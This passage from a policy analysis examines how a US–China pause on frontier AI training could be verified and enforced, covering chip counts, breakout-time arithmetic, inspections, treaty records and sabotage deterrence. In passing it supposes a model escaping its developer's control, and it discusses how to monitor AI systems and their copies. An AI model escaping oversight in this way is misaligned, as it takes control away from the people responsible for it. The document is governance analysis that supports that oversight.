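Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. That is 100 times as many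 as the smaller secret site would need, although nobody has shown that any one owner holds them.

### How better methods erode a fixed limit

How quickly a compute limit loses its effect depends on how fast training methods improve. If they improve by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run achieves as much as one *g*ᵗ times its size would have achieved at the start. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about eight times the size of the one on 10,000 chips. The smaller cluster can therefore match the larger run's original effect when *g*ᵗ = 8, which gives

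*t* = ln 8 / ln *g*

This takes about 1.9 years with a threefold gain each year, or about 1.2 years with a sixfold gain. Governments could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but they would then have to look for ever smaller sites. After two years, a developer could match the original 110 MW run with about 12 MW at threefold gains, or 3 MW at sixfold gains. Satellite images would no longer be a reliable way to find a 3 MW site.

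A pause could slow these gains by restricting research as well as training. If the gain fell to 20% a year, the smaller cluster would take more than 11 years to catch up. Scher guesses that banning frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on research. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to reach the frontier would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster.

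The number of people to monitor is manageable for now. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development. AI systems may soon do much of their work, and anyone with enough chips can copy those systems. Inspectors could monitor an AI system more closely than they could ethically monitor a person, but they would first have to find all the copies.

### What is particular to China

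China makes some of its own AI chips, which do not appear in foreign companies' sales records, so the estimate of 1.12 million chips in China is uncertain. An error of just 1% would be about 11,000 chips, more than the smaller secret site would need. Inspectors could count new chips at the factories of companies such as SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. For chips made before the agreement, they would have to trust Chinese production records. Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's, but this problem will grow if the two governments wait several years to make a deal.

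Foreign records should still cover much of China's computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that Chinese companies could not keep up with the frontier without American help. If they now train mostly on American chips, Nvidia and its customers already know where many of those chips went. Chips in Singapore or Malaysia would be even easier to check, because they are outside China and their suppliers now need American licences. Easier checking is another advantage of offering China rented compute in return for a cap on its models.

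Smuggled chips are missing from official records, and their owners have good reason not to declare them, since they would be admitting to breaking American export controls. Washington might get a more accurate declaration if it promised not to punish anyone for chips declared by a certain date. This concession would be unpopular, but chips are less dangerous when inspectors know about them and can monitor them.

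The United States is also trying to stop new smuggling. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the US and partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration in November promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. This could make chip accounting more reliable in future, but it will not locate chips already in China. China's Foreign Ministry responded with its usual objection to exclusive groupings, so Beijing would probably want a different organisation to count the chips.

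State and military sites are a more serious obstacle. Harack and colleagues describe a conflict between transparency and security, because a country that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal its weaknesses. A satellite image might show a large data centre on a Chinese military base, but not whether the chips were training a frontier model or forecasting the weather. If China refused to let inspectors in, it might be hiding a violation or protecting ordinary military secrets.

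Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the other member has no right to refuse. But as Scher notes, no country has ever used this right. Governments may hold back because they fear a demand in return or don't want to make an accusation that proves false. A similar clause in an AI agreement might deter some cheating, but the United States could not assume it would be able to use it in a crisis.

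China already accepts international inspectors at some civilian nuclear plants, so it could conceivably accept foreign inspection of an AI pause. Inspections limited to commercial data centres would be the easiest for Beijing to accept, but they would leave military sites unchecked.

Beijing might also have trouble finding out what its own companies were doing. When the central government tried to reduce air pollution in the 2010s, local officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local officials might similarly protect an AI company that brings their city jobs and prestige. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that responsibility for AI is also divided among several agencies. A longer version of their article, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*,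 adds that many of China's best technical experts work at institutes that cannot force companies to hand over their models or internal logs.

The central government can intervene when it wants to. According to Delo, it has already sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. China's leaders would therefore have the means to correct a false declaration, though such a declaration would not prove that they had decided to cheat.

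### What China would have to check in America

China would face a harder counting problem than the United States. 80,000 Hours estimates that America has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If that is right, a 1% undercount of America's computing power would miss an amount equal to about 16% of China's total. On the figures used above, that is about 180,000 chips, more than twice as many as a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need. Beijing could therefore reasonably demand a more exact count of American chips than Washington would need of Chinese ones.

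China would have better public information for checking an American pause than the United States would have for checking a Chinese one. Epoch AI has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centres that hold about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips. American companies that sell shares to the public also have to describe their business, and Anthropic disclosed a delay this way in its prospectus. Reporters can investigate the companies, and employees who leave can talk about what worried them. A secret American project would face more of this scrutiny than a Chinese one, unless it was part of a classified government programme.

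The American government does not collect much of the information it would have to declare under a pause, so if it signed one now, it would first have to find out what its own companies were doing. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators. CAISI, which tests models for the federal government, has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

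Employees could report violations, but they need protection. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says there are signs that large majorities in both parties might support protections for AI whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports to Congress. Both measures would be useful even without a treaty, but an American who reported a secret project would have much less to fear than a Chinese employee who did the same.

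American companies would be very reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors. They already accuse Chinese developers of copying their models, and 80,000 Hours thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the parameters of American models, which would give it more access than the US government has. If so, Beijing would learn less from inspections, but that would do little to reassure Congress. Companies could more easily accept a neutral data centre that released only test results, or inspectors who could count chips and look at cables but had no access to the models.

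Some American data centres do classified work, and the Pentagon would object to a Chinese visit as strongly as the Chinese military would to an American one. Washington could not demand access to every suspicious site in China while exempting its own. Equal exemptions for military sites would be easier to agree on, but each country would then have to rely on satellites and intelligence agencies to judge whether the other had moved its frontier training to exempt sites.

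The two governments are far from this kind of access. In mid-November, VOA reported that their channel for AI incidents was not yet working and that officials still relied mostly on direct contact. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about access, verification and security could disrupt even talks on AI safety.

Research on verification could go ahead without either government committing to a pause. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, and contests in which experts try to defeat proposed devices. Shih and colleagues discuss how to develop methods that both countries would trust. American and Chinese engineers could start with a small data centre that contained nothing secret, and test whether they could agree on what its chips had done. This work could shorten the years of preparation that a later agreement would need.

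## What would make both sides keep a pause, and what could be done if China refused

Inspectors might find a secret data centre and still be unable to stop the training inside it. Koopmanschap and Barten survey verification methods but do not specify what should happen after a violation is detected. A government thinking of cheating would care about what would follow at least as much as about the inspectors. If it could gain a lasting advantage before anyone acted, the prospect of getting caught might not deter it.

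### How fast the others must react

Breakout time is the time a party that secretly breaks a pause needs to gain an advantage the others cannot undo. A pause is stable if the others can find the breach and act on it before then:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

*AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to give other governments time to stop it. An AI pause could likewise keep models far enough below a dangerous level that anyone who cheated would need many months to reach it.

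Suppose a pause freezes an American lead of six months. If China secretly resumes training at the pace the frontier moved before the pause, it catches up after six months. If American developers need two months to restart, inspectors have four months to find the Chinese project. China has no such margin if the United States cheats, because it starts six months behind and is seven months behind a month later.

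Catching up would not be enough to give China a permanent lead. Let *L* be the American lead in months when the pause begins, and *K* the lead in months that would be permanent. China would have to close the gap and then pull *K* months ahead, which would take *L* + *K* months at full speed. The United States would need only *K* − *L* months. The table assumes that *L* is six months.

| Lead that would be permanent | Breakout time if China cheats | Breakout time if the US cheats |
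|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 0 months |
| 9 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |

Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Washington would probably want to respond before China caught up, so six months is a more realistic limit for its inspectors than the table's longer times. But if a nine-month lead would be permanent, China would have only three months to detect an American breach and respond, so Beijing could reasonably ask for stricter verification than Washington needs. A cap that Chinese developers could reach would remove this imbalance, because *L* would fall to zero and both countries would have *K* months.

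*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) states the condition formally. The time available to catch a follower's breach is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. This window cannot be too short, because inspectors can only watch so closely. With a four-month window and a 6% chance of finding the project each month, inspectors would catch about 22% of breaches, enough to deter cheating at the modest payoff used earlier. To deter cheating when the incentive is much stronger, they would need to catch 93% of breaches, which would require a 49% chance each month.

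The same paper shows that a pause can become less stable without any visible change. If both countries keep installing chips, the gap between their models stays the same, but either could advance faster after a breach. For example, if new chips let China train at twice the frontier's former speed, it would catch up in three months instead of six, leaving inspectors one month to find the project instead of four. The governments would have to limit new data centres as well as training, or tighten inspections as the chips accumulated.

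A short pause with a fixed end is easier to keep. If a secret Chinese project needs six months to catch up and only four remain, everyone will restart before it succeeds. But according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), developers who expect the governments not to renew the pause will spend its last months preparing to train again, which makes the limits harder to enforce.

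Governments could lengthen breakout time by dismantling data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's models. They acknowledge that this might let a country break out quickly, whereas rebuilding from nothing might take a decade or more. But dismantling would also slow other countries' response to a breakout. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a country that had hidden one would gain a larger head start over a rival that had scrapped its own.

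### Making a breach cost more than it gains

Governments have often taken much longer to respond to treaty violations than an AI pause would allow. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019, and a breach of an AI pause could succeed in a tenth of that time.

MIRI's draft has a much faster timetable. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site. But the council can order one only by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.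 A two-country pause would need something similar, such as a fixed number of inspections each year that neither government could veto.

If one country broke the pause, the obvious penalty would be for the other to resume training. That threat is believable, but carrying it out would end the pause and start the race the pause was meant to prevent. If the evidence were ambiguous, a government would have to either ignore a possible breach or end the agreement over what might be a false alarm.

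Smaller penalties would avoid that choice. Washington could cut off the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Scher and colleagues mention more drastic options that they left out of their draft. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its chip clusters, or new chips could stop working unless both governments kept renewing their licences. The two countries could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a breach. Neither military would like to depend on hardware its rival could turn off, but these penalties would take effect at once and wouldn't require the country that kept the agreement to resume training.

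Chips that report their own use could also make cheating less attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. If the other country can detect the defection immediately and abandon the agreement too, the first gains little. With checks close to real time, which are not yet available, an attempt to race ahead would have to succeed within hours.

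China's reasons to comply with a pause may weaken over time. While it depends on foreign chips, it risks losing rented compute if it cheats. That threat would matter much less if its own factories caught up. The most durable reason to keep a pause would be that both governments believe the technology is dangerous to whoever builds it. The Center for American Progress argues that an agreement on pacing requires mutual self-interest but not trust between the two governments.

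A government might also leave openly. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. The United States and China seem unlikely to comply with those terms if they decided to leave. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later built nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions.

### Whether either country keeps its agreements

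China refused to sign the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, exploded its first bomb the next year and carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept the treaty anyway. They could do so because China was so far behind. An American AI pause today would be much harder to keep if China refused to join.

China announced its last nuclear test in July 1996 and then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which neither it nor the United States has ratified. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020. The treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected no such explosion, though its sensors can miss very small ones. The two countries might have a similar dispute over a secret training run on a few thousand chips, with much less time to settle it.

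China and the United States both have mixed records under the Chemical Weapons Convention. China joined in 1997 and has admitted inspectors, but the United States says it cannot certify that China complies, because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, 11 years after its extended deadline. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. China would presumably want to know whether an American law on AI inspections would contain the same exception.

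China has also resisted limits on its nuclear arsenal, arguing that the United States and Russia have far more warheads. It could similarly argue that the leader in AI should stop first. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks with Washington to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. A dispute about Taiwan could also interrupt an AI agreement, so inspections should continue automatically even when the governments aren't speaking.

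The United States has withdrawn from several agreements that it helped to write. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran deal in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Its exit from the INF Treaty followed a Russian violation, so it is weak evidence that Washington would abandon a partner that kept its word. Leaving the Iran deal hurts American credibility more, because international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

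*AI Breakout Time* argues that the Iran deal collapsed for political reasons that had little to do with its design, and that Iran was a more difficult partner than China. This is a fair defence of using breakout time to design a pause, but American politics would threaten an AI pause too. President Trump could withdraw from the Iran deal on his own because the Senate had never approved it as a treaty, and past presidents have withdrawn from approved treaties as well. A pause that Congress also wrote into domestic law would be harder to abandon, because American companies would still have to obey the law after a president withdrew from the agreement.

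Washington has so far relied on voluntary promises about AI. Amodei welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence because it encouraged companies to let evaluators in, but a company that ignored the accord wouldn't be breaking any law. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that the United States would enforce a pause on companies it hasn't been willing to regulate.

Nuclear and chemical weapons belong to governments, which rarely use them and can often wait years to resolve a dispute. AI models are commercial products, and companies would press both governments to let them resume training. So the treaty records are better evidence of how each government behaves when an agreement becomes inconvenient than of whether an AI pause would last.

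### Commitments from easiest to hardest

The two governments could build up to a pause in stages. Scher and colleagues outline one path that starts with declarations and information exchanges, moves to tested verification, and ends with binding limits. The table ranks five commitments by how much a government would have to give up to keep them. Those that require giving up the least are not always the easiest to check.

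| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | Difficulty of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI incidents | Embarrassment | A concealed incident may never come to light |
| Shared test methods | Some loss of secrecy | Each side can try out the other's methods |
| Waiting period before new models do AI research | Weeks or months of progress | Inspectors need access inside companies |
| Compute ceiling | Larger models | Fairly easy if the ceiling is high, very hard if it is low |
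| Full stop to training | All further progress from training | Easy if data centres shut down, hard if they keep running existing models |

Beijing has already agreed to a channel for incidents, so repeating that promise would show almost nothing about its willingness to cooperate. Promptly reporting that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control would be much stronger evidence, because the report would embarrass a Chinese company and expose a weakness to a rival.

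In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. Sharing test methods would show that China was interested in safety, but not that it was willing to slow down. Sharing results for unreleased models would be stronger evidence. MIRI's staged plan includes advance notice of major training runs and confidential annual reports on the most consequential AI systems and the data centres that run them.

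Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models would exempt safety work, according to Diario TI. To check compliance, inspectors would need to know what a company was doing with an unreleased model, and whether its "safety work" was also making the next model more capable. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside companies and calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspections of whole laboratories. If Beijing accepted a waiting period with foreign inspectors, it would be its first limit on the speed of AI development. Letting inspectors in would be stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions than agreeing to the short delay.

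How much China's agreement to a compute ceiling would show about its willingness to slow down depends on how low the ceiling is. China would give up little by accepting a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP if its developers lacked the chips for a training run that large. If it accepted a ceiling below the size of the next run its companies had planned, it would be giving up a run they could otherwise have carried out.

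If China accepted a full stop, that would show it preferred stopping to racing, but not why. Its leaders might fear losing control of AI, or they might expect to fall further behind and want time to improve their chips. Either motive could lead them to sign, but only the fear of losing control would give them a reason to keep the pause once Chinese chips had caught up.

### If China refused

The United States could start a pause that lapses unless China joins by a fixed date. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban less than two months later, although they had been negotiating for years. AI Frontiers argues that if AI had made the world very unstable, China would have a strong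 incentive to reciprocate if the United States slowed down first and offered mutual inspections.

The main objection is that China could gain by stalling. If it kept training during a three-month American pause, it could close half of a six-month American lead while negotiating an agreement it had no intention of signing. In 1961 the Soviet Union ended an informal moratorium on nuclear tests with a large series of tests, evidently prepared in advance. Washington could limit the damage by setting the pause to expire automatically and extending it only after inspectors had entered Chinese data centres. Even the campaign group PauseAI, which supports a pause starting in the United States, says countries cannot be expected to give up their competitive advantage for long if others don't stop.

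Amodei proposes that American developers slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. This doesn't require China's cooperation, and the developers could speed up again if the lead became too small. It could be combined with a pause that lapses, but it gains little time. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's treaty, the speaker objects that plans to stay ahead of China allow only a couple of months for making AI safe. That is almost useless to anyone who thinks the problem needs decades, but more attractive to people who think a few months of testing would prevent the worst accidents.

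A third option is for a coalition to put pressure on countries that stay out. Proposals for an AI treaty based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which called for a worldwide moratorium. MIRI's much more detailed draft limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence.

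Countries that refuse to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members could then impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members would agree not to retaliate against these actions if they are necessary and proportionate.

This plan depends on China joining the coalition. Scher and colleagues think Washington and Beijing could together persuade or suppress everyone else, but they warn that an agreement between only those two would probably last just a couple of years before another country caught up. If China refused, the allies could still deny it chips, but China would not be bound by the promise not to retaliate. China also has nuclear weapons and its own chip industry, so methods that might stop a small country would be much more dangerous and less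 effective against it.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a closed coalition cannot get the verification or legitimacy it needs to manage risks that cross its borders. Allied inspectors would have no right to enter Chinese laboratories, and Beijing would describe the coalition as an attempt to hold China back. The allies could partly answer this by accepting the limits they ask of China and promising it equal terms if it joined.

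The remaining option does not require an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that countries deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then bribe insiders or quietly corrupt the model's training, and later openly attack the power or cooling systems. If that failed, it might bomb the data centre.

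They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Sabotage would still have to meet the stability condition, since spies must find a project before it succeeds. But a cyberattack could take effect faster than a rival could restart its training, so the rival would have more time to detect the project. It would also stop the dangerous project without adding a second one.

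*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that such a standoff is stable only if each country can see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. The only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

Iran's nuclear programme shows how sabotage can escalate. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, but the programme continued and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The same sequence between the United States and China could end in a nuclear war. The governments would also have to agree on which projects were threatening enough to attack, and there may be no obvious point at which to act because AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues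 recommend communicating these limits in advance and building data centres far from cities. Those precautions would make an attack less likely to start a wider conflict, but they require some of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

If China refused, a temporary pause or pacing within the lead would be a better first response than an attack on a Chinese data centre. Washington could reverse either one if it had misjudged Beijing, but it could not easily reverse an attack.

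### If China asked for a pause and the United States refused

The United States might instead be the side that refuses, since Trump opposes a slowdown more openly than Xi does. Beijing could make the same temporary offer, stopping its own training for three months and inviting inspectors to check. If American companies kept going, their lead would grow from six months to nine. Because China is already behind, its willingness to risk this would be strong evidence that it was serious, and would undermine the American argument that China won't stop. As long as China kept its promise, the United States could stop too without any danger of a Chinese company overtaking it.

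China would find it hard to force the United States to pause. In a forum thread called *Could China Unilaterally Cause an AI Pause?*, one contributor argues that China could impose a permanent halt if it made this its absolute priority, if necessary by firing missiles at every rival data centre. Another thinks it definitely could not, because the United States spent trillions of dollars in Afghanistan and still failed to keep the Taliban out of power. The comparison is imperfect, since destroying data centres is easier than governing a country. But an attack on American soil would risk nuclear retaliation, so China has no reliable way to make the United States stop.

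The thread also raises the possibility of China seizing Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made. This could delay both American and Chinese AI, but it would risk a war. China has safer ways to influence the United States, such as withholding minerals that American industry needs or offering trade concessions.

A US government that rejected a Chinese offer to stop would also have to consider the risk of Chinese sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that China would not sit idle while an American project tried to build superintelligence and gain permanent dominance. Chinese leaders would have even more reason to act if Washington had already rejected their offer.
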